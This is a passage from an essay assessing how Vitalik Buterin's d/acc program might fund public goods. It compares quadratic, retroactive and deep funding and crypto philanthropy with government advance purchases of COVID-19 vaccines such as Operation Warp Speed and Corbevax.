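Buterin answers Nielsen, most fully in *d/acc*, by proposing to fund public goods without a central planner, which he calls essential to the whole program. A company that gives up control over its product, for instance by publishing its vaccine recipe, also gives up many of the usual ways of charging for it. Buterin wants a mechanism that pays for public goods about as accurately and openly as markets pay for private ones.

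Quadratic funding, which he, Hitzig and Weyl designed, is the best known attempt. People give what they like to projects they value, and a sponsor tops up each project by a formula:

total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Here each c is one person's contribution. If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots add up to 100, and the project receives 100², or $10,000. The donors supply $100, and a matching pool must supply the other $9,900. If one person gives $100, the square root is 10, the project receives 10², or $100, and the pool adds nothing. The formula therefore heavily subsidizes projects with many backers and leaves a project with only one backer for that person to fund.

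The formula uses squares and square roots to remove the incentive to free ride. Once 100 people have given $1 each, an extra cent from any one of them raises the project's total by about a dollar, as would a tax that made all 100 pay another cent. Someone who would pay more if everyone else did therefore has the same reason to give more on her own. Under the model's assumptions, each person keeps giving until her own benefit from another dollar of funding equals her share of the sum of square roots. Those shares add up to one, so giving stops when another dollar of funding would bring the town exactly one dollar of total benefit, which is the efficient level.

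In the basic version of their model, Buterin and colleagues raise the $9,900 with an equal tax on every citizen. If the 100 donors were the only citizens, each would pay $99 in tax on top of the $1 she gave, so the arrangement would amount to a $100 tax with donations serving as a kind of vote. They say much the same in a footnote about widely supported projects, where donations supply only a small fraction of the money and serve mainly to reveal what people want. The tax also makes the result a little worse, because donors who realize that their gifts will raise everyone's tax bill give less. In one version of the model, funding stops while another dollar would still do about $2 of good, though that is far better than $1,000.

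For real uses, the three expected the money to come from philanthropists or a dedicated government appropriation. Quadratic funding is therefore an alternative to having officials and legislators choose what to pay for, not to having the state pay. A government could adopt it now, and some already do something similar. When the paper appeared, New York City was matching small donations to local election campaigns at six to one.

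Sponsors have limited money, so the paper includes a capped version of the formula. A project gets a fraction α of what the full formula would give it, plus 1 − α of what its donors gave. With α at 0.1, the 100 donors' project receives $1,090 instead of $10,000. Funding then stops when another dollar would still do about $10 of good. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (Pasquini, 2020) studied Gitcoin, the main platform for such rounds in the Ethereum community. Donors there tended to spread small gifts over many projects, which earns the most matching under the formula, and the matching money ran out early in each round. The paper also found a good deal of donors backing each other's projects, which may have been friendship or may have been people trading donations to draw on the pool.

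The formula is easy to cheat. Even with α at 0.1, someone who poses as 20 donors and gives her own project $1 under each name spends $20 and gets back at least $40. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that under the original design, two real people who each put in a billion dollars could also take nearly the whole pool. He later devised a version that caps how much matching any pair of donors can bring in, so an attacker with *k* accounts can take at most an amount proportional to *k*².

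Buterin and colleagues thought that quadratic funding needed reliable identity checks, audits and heavy penalties for fraud. Governments do these things routinely, but a voluntary project has to build its own systems for them. Gitcoin's rounds in October 2025 required donors to reach a minimum score from an identity service, and gave less weight to people who had donated to only one project. According to *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* (2025), the founders of a security tool called Recon, who had spent a lot of time promoting their appeal, were surprised to come fifth in money donated but only 28th in matching. The organizers explained that just nine of Recon's donations, worth about $150, had qualified, and that four of the nine came from people who had supported nothing else. Those four may have been loyal users, but the formula can't distinguish loyal users from a block of votes.

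### Paying afterward, and paying what a project depends on

Retroactive funding rewards useful work after it is done. A team does the work at its own expense and applies for a reward once the results are in, and a panel of judges decides how much the work was worth. Optimism, a blockchain network built on Ethereum, has been the main sponsor and pays in its own token, OP. Its reason is that people find it easier to agree on what was useful in the past than on what might be useful in the future.

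In the largest round, which paid 30 million OP (then about $90 million) to 501 recipients in January 2024, 146 judges, known as badge holders, had to consider 644 projects. Gitcoin (2024) judged this too many for thorough evaluation, and reported that some applicants had polished their profiles to win votes instead of showing what they had achieved. In a later round, Optimism gave each voter a category of only 20 to 30 projects. It also let the voters set the size of the budget, up to 8 million OP. People often spend more freely when the money isn't their own, and 62 of the 111 voters chose the maximum, according to Open Source Observer, which analyzes data on open-source projects.

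Paying afterward also seems badly suited to protection against rare disasters. If no pandemic occurs for 15 years, a panel can't easily tell whether a sewage-testing network would have detected one. The panel could reward lesser results, such as catching each winter's flu early, but the network would still need money in the meantime. Investors might provide that money in return for a share of the reward, if they trust that it will be paid.

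Buterin admits that both quadratic and retroactive funding have problems. In *d/acc* he accepts the common criticism that quadratic funding quickly becomes a popularity contest, in which projects spend much of their effort campaigning and those people see every day beat those working in the background. Retroactive funding by a small panel reduces this but favors people who know the panelists. Gitcoin's results fit both complaints. Gitcoin found that the top tenth of projects in its spring 2025 round took about 45% of the quadratic matching money, and that retroactive rewards were even more concentrated because a few influential badge holders drove the decisions. Gitcoin says reviews of the autumn round found quadratic funding less effective at identifying deeper infrastructure work.

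Deep funding, his latest attempt, starts from the observation that people answer big questions about value badly. In a famous study, people offered about $80 to save 2,000 birds, and about the same to save 20,000 or 200,000. Deep funding asks smaller questions, in this order:

1. The organizers draw a map of which projects depend on which others.
2. Human jurors each get a small random sample of comparisons, such as whether project A or project B contributed more to project C, and by how much.
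3. Anyone may submit an AI model that fills in all the comparisons the jurors did not make.
4. The organizers combine the models, giving weight to those that best match the jurors' answers, and divide the money accordingly.

Suppose an open vaccine design depends on a public database of virus sequences and a free program for reading them. If the final weights give the database three-quarters of the credit that goes to outside projects and the program one-quarter, then $100,000 set aside for the design's dependencies is split into $75,000 for the database and $25,000 for the program. The program's developers get paid even if the public has never heard of them. The jurors have time to think about each question, and no single AI developer controls the answer. Gitcoin tried the method in late 2025 with $350,000, 98 code repositories and about 500 evaluations by 50 people. The trial showed that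 the method can be run, but not that it picks better projects.

Deep funding suits software because programs normally list the other programs they use. Nobody keeps a similar list of what caused a fall in infections, which may be partly due to filters, masks, sick pay and the weather. Deep funding also still needs someone to supply the $100,000.

All three methods are better suited to paying for designs than for installing them. Buterin came close to this distinction in *We should talk less about public goods funding and more about open source funding* (2025). He argued that research on clean air benefits the whole world and is best done in the open, whereas providing clean air in a particular place is an "infrastructure building" problem that democratic communities and corporations both face. With an open design, a town doesn't have to pay to invent a filter, but it must still buy the filters,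 hire people to change them, and include the buildings whose owners don't care.

### How much money each source has

Gitcoin has distributed tens of millions of dollars since 2019. Its autumn 2025 round distributed just over $1.8 million, with $1.175 million from Gitcoin and about $632,500 from partners. In the two parts of the round that used quadratic funding for open-source software, 1,286 donors gave $36,657 and the matching pool added $300,000 (Luz, 2025, *GG24 OSS QF on Giveth Retrospective*). Donors therefore supplied about 11% of the money in those two parts.

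The number of donors has also fallen. The spring 2025 round had 9,991, down from 28,190 in the comparable round a year earlier. Luz attributes some of the fall to a new platform and a drop in the number of projects from 496 to 64, but also reports that public goods funding slowed across platforms in 2025 and that donors were tired.

Optimism seemed likely to last longer because it had set aside 859 million OP, a fifth of all its tokens, for retroactive rewards, but it has since paused them. Optimism's *Collective Year 4 Budget Update and Year 5 Budget Outlook* (2026) reports that 81.4 million OP has been committed so far, less than a tenth of the reserve, and forecasts no payments between May 2026 and April 2027. The network now spends mainly on winning business customers and attracting users to its main chain, and it uses up to half of its revenue to buy back its own tokens. A private sponsor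 can change its priorities at any time, and a team that had counted on being paid afterward has no recourse.

Even Ethereum has trouble funding its core developers. *ETH Needs $30M For Core Developers* (Mathew, 2026) reports that Trent Van Epps, a former Ethereum Foundation lead, warned in June 2026 of a $20 million structural shortfall. That is small compared with the network's value, about $450 billion in 2024. Ethereum's holders are rich, well informed and directly dependent on the developers, yet they still leave one another to pay. If free riding persists there, it is hard to see why voluntary giving would overcome it among people who have never thought about airborne disease.

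*Reforming ETH public goods funding in 2026+*, a post on Gitcoin's forum, draws a similar lesson. According to the post, most of the money for Ethereum's public goods still comes from traditional grant programs. It recommends replacing hope that "donors show up" with automatic funding from transaction fees, interest on deposits, and licenses that charge companies for building closed products on open code. A fee on every transaction is close to a tax, and it might well work inside a blockchain. But a blockchain can charge only its users, and most of the people a sewage laboratory protects aren't users.

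The largest sum that crypto has produced for d/acc's kind of work came by accident. During the 2021 boom, somebody sent Buterin a large number of Shiba Inu tokens, a memecoin. He gave many of them to CryptoRelief, a group formed to help India through its Covid emergency. He expected it to get at most $25 million for them before the price collapsed, but he told 80,000 Hours that it got $470 million. CryptoRelief spent more than half on Covid relief and on improving India's biomedical infrastructure. Another part went to Balvi, a fund that supports open-source work against airborne disease worldwide, including early detection, research on long Covid, more comfortable masks, home tests, air filters and ultraviolet lamps.

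Balvi is probably the best evidence that private money can advance d/acc's program, since it paid for things that governments were neglecting. But the money came from one man who gave away a windfall, rather than from quadratic funding or any other new mechanism. The windfall depended on a bubble, so nobody can plan to repeat it.

Some funders of medical research and development get all or most of their money from governments. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) is the US agency that helps companies take vaccines, drugs and tests through the expensive late stages of development. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, mostly with government money. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds medical research of every kind.

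| Source | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Gitcoin, autumn 2025 round | $1.8 million | Mostly Ethereum software and related research |
| Optimism, largest retroactive round | About $90 million, in tokens | Work useful to Optimism |
| CryptoRelief and Balvi | $470 million, once | Covid relief in India; work on airborne disease |
| BARDA, fiscal 2024 | About $1 billion | Late development of vaccines, drugs and tests |
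| CEPI, plan for 2022–26 | $3.5 billion sought over five years | Vaccines against epidemic diseases |
| Gates Foundation, 2026 | About $9 billion | Global health, farming, education |
| NIH, fiscal 2024 | About $47 billion | Medical research of all kinds |

These budgets are not directly comparable, because most of the NIH's money goes to cancer, aging and other subjects unrelated to pandemics, and most of Gitcoin's goes to software that doesn't protect against disease. Still, the windfall of 2021 came to nearly half of BARDA's annual budget, so private money is not always trivial. The Gates Foundation spends about nine times as much as BARDA. Philanthropy on that scale could pay for a lot of defense, but a foundation that answers to a handful of trustees hardly fits Buterin's idea of decentralization.

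### The $5 billion that nobody spent

In the same interview, Buterin listed air filtering and better vaccines, then complained that many such measures aren't happening even though they require no authoritarianism and "maybe at most $5 billion of government money". Wiblin agreed that governments had provided little funding, though the costs were trivial compared with the gains. Buterin joked that "crypto dog people" might have to finish the job.

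A critic can point out that Buterin assumed governments would pay when he put a price on defense. Raising $5 billion would take almost 2,800 Gitcoin rounds the size of the last one, or more than ten windfalls like the one from 2021. The same sum is about a tenth of the NIH's annual budget. Only the largest foundations could find that much, and they have other commitments.

Buterin's defenders can reply that governments had the money and did not spend it. They knew what a pandemic costs and the measures were cheap, but by 2024 most politicians had turned to other issues. Buterin calls governments "penny-pinching" and says they think about the next election. Someone who wants clean indoor air before the next pandemic has little reason to wait for governments to provide it.

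The remark is good evidence that Buterin does not underrate the state as a source of money. It is also good evidence that governments don't always pay for what they can afford, so critics who recommend public funding need to explain why governments would provide it this time. Buterin is a little too quick to dismiss compulsion, because the $5 billion of government money would come from taxes. He evidently doesn't count ordinary taxation as authoritarian, which leaves more room for the state than some of his followers might like.

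He didn't break down the figure, but he spoke of getting technologies ready, and $5 billion wouldn't cover much more than that. The United States alone had about 5.9 million commercial buildings in 2018, so the money would come to about $850 per building, with nothing left for homes or other countries. It might pay to develop and test good equipment, and perhaps to equip some hospitals. Putting clean air nearly everywhere would cost far more, and the case for government to help pay gets stronger as the cost rises.

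### Governments free ride as well

A tax solves the town's problem because the council can make every resident pay, but no one can make every country pay. Suppose a network of laboratories costs $100 million a year and gives each of ten countries warnings worth $20 million. Together they gain $200 million, but a country that paid for the whole network itself would lose $80 million, so each would prefer the other nine to pay. The governments are in the same position as the residents who kept their $10.

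Government funding for pandemic preparedness appears to fall short, much as this reasoning predicts. In 2022 the WHO and the World Bank estimated that preparing for pandemics would take another $10.5 billion a year in international funding. The Pandemic Fund, which governments set up that year to help fill the gap, began with about $2 billion in pledges to cover several years. CEPI asked for $3.5 billion for its five-year plan and had commitments of about $1.5 billion by the end of its main fundraising summit.

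Public money isn't always steadier than Optimism's, either. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines because the new health secretary doubted the technology. The projects were worth nearly $500 million, about as much as CryptoRelief had raised in total.

Buterin argues in *We should talk less about public goods funding and more about open source funding* that if people build something for national defense and would be unwilling to publish the design, it may be a public good for their country but probably isn't one for the world. Weapons are the clearest example. Voters keep nearly all the benefit of a missile that defends their own territory, while a published vaccine design also helps foreigners who paid nothing for it. This difference probably helps explain why governments spend generously on missiles and sparingly on shared vaccine designs.

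Private donors have an advantage here because borders matter less to them. Balvi can fund a laboratory on any continent without justifying foreign spending to voters. Quadratic funding could in principle let people in a hundred countries show which shared defenses they value, but it would still need a matching pool. Only governments could fill a large enough pool, and they are tempted to leave the funding to others.

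Governments have occasionally paid for shared protection rather than leaving the bill to others. The campaign that eradicated smallpox between 1967 and 1980 cost about $300 million. Countries where the disease was still spreading paid roughly two-thirds, and foreign governments and international bodies paid most of the rest. The United States had had no cases for decades, but it was spending well over $100 million a year on vaccination and quarantine to keep the disease out, so it could recover its whole contribution within months of ending those measures. A government that pays to watch for a virus nobody has seen yet can expect no such saving, which may be one reason the money is harder to raise.

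## How governments bought COVID-19 vaccines before they were proven

Once COVID-19 had arrived, rich governments spent heavily on vaccines. On May 15, 2020, the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a joint effort by its defense and health departments to produce 300 million vaccine doses, with the first ready by January 2021. It relied on advance purchase agreements, contracts to buy a product before anyone knows whether it works. The program is probably the best example for critics of d/acc, because it helped deliver, in less than a year, a defense that Buterin wanted. But the government mostly funded and bought the vaccines, while private companies designed and made them.

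### Old research and six candidates

Public money had supported the underlying science for decades. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions that cells use to make a harmless piece of a virus, so that the immune system learns to recognize it. Researchers had to make artificial mRNA that did not cause severe inflammation, wrap it in tiny particles of fat that could carry it into cells, and work out the shape of the spike protein that coronaviruses use to enter cells. They also had to combine these advances into a vaccine that was safe to inject. Lalani, Nagar and colleagues (2023), in *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, looked up the grants behind these inventions and found $337 million in directly related US spending between 1985 and 2019. BARDA supplied $148 million of it, the NIH $116 million and the Department of Defense $72 million.

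CryptoRelief's windfall would have covered that sum, but nobody in 1995 could have known which grants would prove relevant. The search found 2,676 NIH grants connected with the scientists' papers, and Lalani and colleagues judged only 34 of them to be directly related to the vaccines. The sum also leaves out spending by companies, foundations and other countries, according to CIDRAP's *35 years of US investment in research*. Canada, for example, paid for much of the work on fat particles.

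*Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the US Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how officials chose which vaccines to back. A candidate needed promising early data, a realistic chance of entering a large trial between July and November 2020, and a manufacturing method that could yield more than 100 million doses by the middle of 2021. Officials chose six candidates, two from each of three technologies. Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech used mRNA. Janssen and AstraZeneca put genetic instructions for the coronavirus's spike protein inside a disabled cold virus. Novavax and Sanofi-GSK made the protein itself and added an ingredient to strengthen the immune response. The protein method was well established, while the other two were newer but were expected to be faster.

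### Trials and factories at the same time

A company normally runs small trials, waits for the results, runs larger trials, and prepares for mass production only near the end. This is slow, but if the vaccine fails early, the company avoids paying for the most expensive steps. Under Operation Warp Speed, companies overlapped the trial phases and started large-scale manufacturing before the trials finished. They still ran the large trials. The first two vaccines showed about 95% efficacy, and investigators had monitored volunteers for about two months after the second dose. The overlap mainly put money at risk, since a failed trial would have made the finished doses worthless.

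The government took on much of that risk. By November 2020 it had made awards worth $12.8 billion for development and an initial 600 million doses, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021). Five of the six companies received payments as they reached agreed milestones, whether or not regulators had authorized their vaccines. Moderna, for instance, got $430 million in April 2020 for trials and other development. In August the government ordered 100 million doses from the company at $12.25 each. To reward speed, it promised another $3 a dose, up to $300 million in total, if regulators authorized the vaccine by the end of January 2021.

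| Company | Technology | First production order, for 100 million doses | Result in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion | Authorized December 11, 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $1.2 billion | Authorized December 18, 2020 |
| Janssen | Disabled cold virus | $1 billion | Authorized February 27, 2021 |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion | Authorized July 2022 |
| AstraZeneca | Disabled cold virus | $1.2 billion | Never authorized, though Britain and many other countries used it |
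| Sanofi-GSK | Protein | $1.8 billion | Never authorized |

Pfizer accepted no US money for development, and its contract paid $19.50 a dose only after authorization and delivery. Unlike the other five companies, it did not have to let officials into its factories. Its vaccine was the first to win US authorization, so at least one company could run its trials without American money. But Pfizer was large enough to absorb a loss, and the order guaranteed it a buyer if the vaccine worked. The German government had also granted up to €375 million to BioNTech, the much smaller partner that had developed the vaccine. According to CIDRAP, Lalani and colleagues also concluded that the two companies could not have made the vaccine without licensed technology from US-funded research.

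Companies needed more from the government than money. Representatives of one factory told GAO that they waited 4 to 12 weeks for materials that had usually shipped within a week. Officials used the Defense Production Act to move 18 of the vaccine makers' supply contracts ahead of other customers' orders. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw construction at factories, the State Department helped speed up visas for foreign technicians, and the program asked for 16 defense personnel to work in quality control at two plants. Even a philanthropist with $20 billion to spend on doses could not have ordered a supplier to serve vaccine makers first.

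The government did less well at supervising production. It had reserved space at a Baltimore factory run by Emergent BioSolutions. In early 2021, workers there ruined about 15 million doses' worth of Janssen vaccine by contaminating it with ingredients for AstraZeneca's.

Delivery also started badly, and the federal government proved better at buying vaccines than at distributing them. By January 31, 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what they owed by the end of March. According to *Analysing the Launch of COVID-19 Vaccine National Rollouts*, 31 million doses had arrived by mid-January, but health workers had given only 12 million. State officials often did not know how many doses they would get or when, which made it hard to plan local vaccination drives. The pace then improved, and by March 27 health workers had given almost 148 million doses.

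### Britain's smaller version

Britain set up its Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020 under Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who reported directly to the prime minister. By early December it had contracts for 267 million doses of five vaccines, at an expected cost of £2.9 billion, and provisional agreements for two more. It had committed £914 million in advance payments, most of which it could not have recovered if the vaccines had failed. According to *Global COVID-19 Vaccine Inequity*, public and charitable funders also sped up the AstraZeneca vaccine, which Oxford University scientists had designed.

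The taskforce was a small team that recruited many of its experts from industry. State capacity in this case lay in the government's ability to hire people who understood vaccines, give them authority, and spend hundreds of millions of pounds on their judgment, rather than in a large permanent bureaucracy. On December 8, 2020, Britain gave the first dose of a fully tested COVID-19 vaccine outside a trial.

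### Why companies would have waited

Suppose a vaccine has a 40% chance of working and a factory for it costs $500 million. A company that waits for the trial results builds the factory only if the vaccine works, so it spends $200 million on average. Building at once costs the full $500 million, which is $300 million more on average. The company gets little in return for the extra spending if its customers have ordered a fixed number of doses at a fixed price, because waiting would only delay the same revenue by a few months.

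Everyone else gains much more from an early start. Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* that the pandemic cost the world $1 trillion a month, counting lost output and damage to health and education. At that rate, an early factory that ended the pandemic just one day sooner whenever the vaccine worked would be worth about $13 billion on average.

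They estimated that the capacity to make 3 billion courses a year, where a course is all the doses one person needs, was worth $17.4 trillion, or about $5,800 a course. This average overstates the value of adding capacity, because the first courses go to the people at greatest risk. But capacity for another billion courses a year would still have been worth $989 a course if it was ready in April 2021, or $576 if it was ready in July. Manufacturers were getting between $6 and $40 a course. No company could charge close to the full value without public outrage, and few governments would have paid it, so companies had far too little reason to expand capacity.

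The estimates depend on generous assumptions. The model has people using every available course until 70% of the world has had one, which understates how many would refuse vaccination. Several of the economists had also advised governments and international bodies to buy more vaccine. But the extra capacity would have been worth more than its price even if the estimates were much too high. Based on lost output alone, they put its value at $288 or more a course, about seven times the highest price.

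Governments also tended to order doses when they should have paid for factory capacity. If a country orders 100 million courses, a company can fill the order in one year with a large factory or in four with a small one. The small factory is cheaper and brings in the same revenue. A deadline helps only if missing it carries a heavy penalty, and companies will not accept penalties anywhere near the full cost of delay. Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, in *Preparing for a Pandemic*, therefore recommend that buyers pay for factories directly and bear most of the risk that the vaccine fails. Extra factories also speed up supply for other countries, whereas an order for doses often just puts the buyer ahead of poorer ones.

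By this standard, governments did too little. In Marginal Revolution's *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply* (2021), the economist Alex Tabarrok, one of Castillo's coauthors, complained that governments had spent trillions on economic support but perhaps $20 billion on vaccines. He still thought the vaccine purchases were well worthwhile. If they raised the world's capacity from 2 billion to 3 billion vaccine courses a year, they were worth $2.4 trillion.

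### Six chances of success

A buyer who backs several vaccine candidates can be fairly confident that at least one will work, even when a company with only one has to worry that it will fail. Suppose each candidate has a 40% chance of success and their results are independent. The chance that three candidates all fail is 0.6³, or about 22%, so the chance of at least one success is about 78%. With six candidates, the chance that all fail drops to 0.6⁶, or about 5%, and the chance of at least one success rises to about 95%.

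The sixth candidate raises the chance of a success by only about three percentage points. But if a success ends the pandemic just one month sooner, at $1 trillion a month, those three points are worth about $31 billion to the world. A contract costs $1 billion or more, so a country that gets a quarter of the benefit, or nearly $8 billion, should sign one, while a country that gets a hundredth, or about $310 million, should leave the sixth vaccine to someone else. Large countries therefore had a selfish reason to buy a wide range of vaccines, and many smaller ones had a reason to rely on large countries to do so.

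Real vaccine candidates don't succeed or fail independently. All six American choices targeted the spike protein, so they might all have failed if it had been a poor target. If there is a 10% risk that a shared flaw makes every candidate fail, and each still has a 40% chance of success overall, the chance that at least one of six succeeds drops from 95% to about 87%. Choosing several technologies reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Britain went a little further by ordering a vaccine from Valneva that used the whole inactivated virus, though the government canceled the contract in 2021.

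Private buyers can use the same method, since the arithmetic doesn't depend on who is buying. In 2022 Stripe, Alphabet and several other companies launched Frontier, which promised to buy $925 million worth of carbon removal from suppliers, most of which had not yet proved they could deliver it. But Frontier's whole commitment is about 2% of what the world spent on advance purchases of COVID-19 vaccines.

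### What the public got for its money

From 1985 to March 2022, the US government spent at least $31.9 billion on mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, according to Lalani and colleagues. About $29.2 billion of that bought 2 billion doses, half of them for donation abroad. Another $2.2 billion paid for trials during the pandemic.

The number of lives that vaccines saved is much less certain. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, modeled the epidemic in 185 countries and territories with and without the vaccinations that took place. Using official death counts, they estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths by December 8, 2021. Because many countries miss a lot of deaths, they also fitted the model to excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year, which raised the estimate to 19.8 million.

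*Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination During 2020-2024* (Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues, 2025) gives a far lower estimate, even though it covers a much longer period. It estimates that vaccination prevented 2.5 million deaths by October 2024, with a plausible range of 1.4 million to 4 million.

Part of the difference comes from how people would have behaved without vaccines. Watson and colleagues modeled the same underlying rate of contact and spread with and without vaccines. But if deaths had kept climbing, governments would probably have closed more schools and businesses, and frightened people would have stayed home. Fewer people would then have died than the model implies, but with more isolation and compulsion. Some of the vaccines' benefit would therefore have been freedom rather than lives saved, which is the kind of benefit Buterin expects from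 good defenses.

Watson and colleagues attribute 15.5 million of their 19.8 million prevented deaths to the direct protection of vaccinated people, rather than to slower spread of the virus. Most of the gap between the two estimates must therefore come from disagreement about how many of those people would otherwise have caught the virus and died. Ioannidis has argued since early in the pandemic that the virus killed a smaller share of infected people than most epidemiologists believed, and his group criticizes earlier studies for relying on strong modeling assumptions. The later years covered by his group's study also add fewer prevented deaths than one might expect, because by then most people had some immunity and the Omicron variant was milder. The true number may well lie between the two estimates.

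The purchases look reasonable even on the low estimate, which the Washington Times (2025) reported as one death prevented for every 5,400 doses. At Pfizer's first US price, those doses would cost about $105,000, and US agencies commonly value preventing one death at around $10 million. But 90% of the people saved were 60 or older, so doses for healthy young adults were much worse value than the average dose.

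*Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* (Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues, 2026) compares the benefits of the vaccines with the full cost of developing and delivering them, which it puts at $79.4 billion. Advance purchases made up $42.7 billion of this, other public and nonprofit funding $13.2 billion, and corporate investment $14.1 billion. The paper estimates a return of $60 to $809 for every dollar, depending on how one values a life.

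These returns rely on Watson's model. The lower one assumes that vaccines saved about 350 million years of life, whereas Ioannidis and colleagues put the total at 15 million. Scaling the benefits down to match leaves about $200 billion against $79 billion in costs. That is still a net gain, but a much smaller one, and counting purchases after 2021 would reduce it further.

None of these figures measures the effect of advance purchasing, because they compare vaccines with no vaccines. Without advance purchases, companies would presumably still have produced some vaccines, but later and in smaller quantities. Castillo and colleagues note that companies usually build factories only after a vaccine has been shown to work, which delays mass vaccination by at least six months. Governments deserve credit for shortening that delay rather than for every life that vaccines saved. That credit is still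 substantial, because the pandemic was killing hundreds of thousands of people a month.

The public might also have got a better deal. *Massive Public Investment Made COVID-19 Vaccines Possible*, an article from the left-leaning think tank CEPR, puts the average price the US government paid for mRNA vaccines at $20.69 a dose, compared with an estimated production cost of $1 to $3. This comparison leaves out the cost of research and the risk of failure, but the government had covered much of both, at least for Moderna. In January 2023, Moderna announced plans to raise its price by nearly 400%. Ramachandran (2023), in *If Left Unchecked*, argues that the government should have attached conditions to its support much earlier.

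Every company except Pfizer agreed that the government could require it to license its recipe and know-how to another company if it went bankrupt or decided to stop production. But officials could not use this power just because they wanted more doses or objected to a higher price. The recipes stayed private even though public money had sped up the vaccines. Buterin has a good answer to the critic here, since he wants the designs to be open.

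### Three open or low-cost vaccines

Rich countries' contracts did much less for poor countries. Watson and colleagues estimated that vaccines prevented about 180,000 deaths in low-income countries in the first year of vaccination, less than 1% of the world total. Several groups tried to make cheaper vaccines or ones that anyone could copy, and their progress is a fairly direct test of whether d/acc could have worked without governments.

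In March 2020 the geneticist Preston Estep and his colleagues began designing a vaccine that people could mix themselves. Their group, the Rapid Deployment Vaccine Collaborative (RaDVaC), published the recipe for anyone to use. The vaccine was a nasal spray containing short fragments of viral protein in chitosan, a substance found in shrimp shells. By July at least 20 people had taken it, including the Harvard geneticist George Church.

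This was close to pure d/acc, and it was very quick. But the group never ran a trial that could show whether the spray prevented disease. John Wentworth, an independent researcher who made the spray at home in early 2021, reported that commercial antibody tests afterward came back negative. Those tests looked for antibodies in his blood and might have missed protection in his nose, so they don't prove that the spray failed. His inconclusive results show why a vaccine design also needs a proper trial. Moderna's main trial enrolled about 30,000 people, and BARDA spent $1.7 billion on the company's trials.

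Soham Sankaran founded PopVax in Hyderabad in 2021 to make mRNA vaccines that poorer countries could afford, with Balvi among its early funders. It did not have a vaccine ready for the public during the pandemic. Private donors funded the company until it had a promising COVID-19 vaccine candidate. In 2024 the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases agreed to sponsor and pay for the candidate's first human trial, as part of a $5 billion government program to develop better COVID-19 vaccines.

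Peter Hotez and Maria Elena Bottazzi, scientists at Texas Children's Hospital and Baylor College of Medicine, developed a vaccine that could be made in yeast, a method many manufacturers already knew, and didn't patent it. Philanthropic donors, including a vodka company that gave $1 million, supplied most of the few million dollars they needed. Operation Warp Speed contributed nothing. The Indian manufacturer Biological E then turned the design into a product called Corbevax.

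The Indian government began funding Corbevax, Biological E's vaccine, well before it was ready. It gave the company a research grant of more than 1 billion rupees (about $14 million). In June 2021, during the final trials, it reserved 300 million doses with an advance payment of 15 billion rupees (about $205 million). Indian regulators authorized Corbevax on December 28, 2021, and the government began using it for children aged 12 to 14 in March 2022. The government paid 145 rupees (a little under $2) a dose, and health workers gave tens of millions of doses.

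Corbevax is the best evidence for d/acc's approach to vaccines. A small team with private money produced an open design for a vaccine that a government could buy for about a tenth of Pfizer's first US price. It also supports the case for advance purchasing, because India used much the same kind of contract as the United States. The price was low partly because Corbevax arrived a year after Pfizer's vaccine, when buyers had more choice. Regulators authorized it after comparing the antibodies it produced with those from AstraZeneca's vaccine, so the developers did not need to run the largest and most expensive kind of trial.

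Volunteers or donors could pay to design each vaccine, but proving that it worked and distributing it cost far more. No group reached the public on a large scale without a government paying for that later work. Three projects are a small sample, and a larger Balvi might have taken RaDVaC or PopVax further. But their experience supports a division of labor in which open groups design vaccines and governments test and buy them.

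Some governments went further and made vaccines themselves. China's state-owned Sinopharm, Russia's Gamaleya Institute and Cuba's state laboratories all developed vaccines that their countries used widely. These cases show that public provision is possible, but the American and British programs relied on private manufacturers, so they are evidence for public funding and purchasing rather than for public factories.

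### After the emergency

Buterin told 80,000 Hours that the vaccine programs had been a huge success before the effort stalled. He plausibly attributes the loss of interest to COVID-19 being bad enough to require a response but not bad enough for everyone to agree on one. He thinks a disease that killed 45% of its victims would have produced political unity within weeks.

Britain soon gave up some of its new capacity. The government had put more than £200 million into a national vaccine manufacturing center near Oxford. In 2022 it sold the unfinished building to Catalent, an American company that later shelved its plans for the site. Bingham had warned that officials were losing the expertise they had gained.

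The United States went further and canceled work that was already in progress. In May 2025 the health department ended its awards to Moderna for an mRNA vaccine against pandemic flu, worth $766 million in total. In August it cut back the 22 BARDA projects, ending some contracts, narrowing others and rejecting several proposals, though it let a few late-stage projects finish. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, argued that mRNA vaccines do not protect well against infections of the upper airways. He was partly right, because protection against catching COVID-19 faded within months. But protection against dying of it lasted much longer and accounts for most of the lives saved in both Watson's and Ioannidis's estimates.

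The uncertainty continued into 2026. In January Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, said the company did not plan to invest in new late-stage vaccine trials because of opposition from American officials. In March Chandrabhatla, Narahari and colleagues (2026) reported in *National Institutes of Health Funding for RNA Vaccine Research* that NIH funding in the field faced increased scrutiny, and warned that this could threaten decades of progress. In November, when Benjamin and colleagues published their estimate of the return on pandemic vaccine research spending, they were still pointing to cuts in it.

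Other funders have so far replaced only part of the money the United States canceled, though one would expect them to have replaced most of it if governments were unnecessary. In December 2025 CEPI, which depends mainly on governments, agreed to give Moderna up to $54.3 million for a large trial of the flu vaccine. This kept the vaccine in development, but the sum is about 7% of the canceled amount. Bancel's decision also suggests that private investment in vaccines depends on whether companies expect governments to buy them. The cancellations show that the American government is an unreliable customer, but they don't show that vaccine makers can do without government customers.

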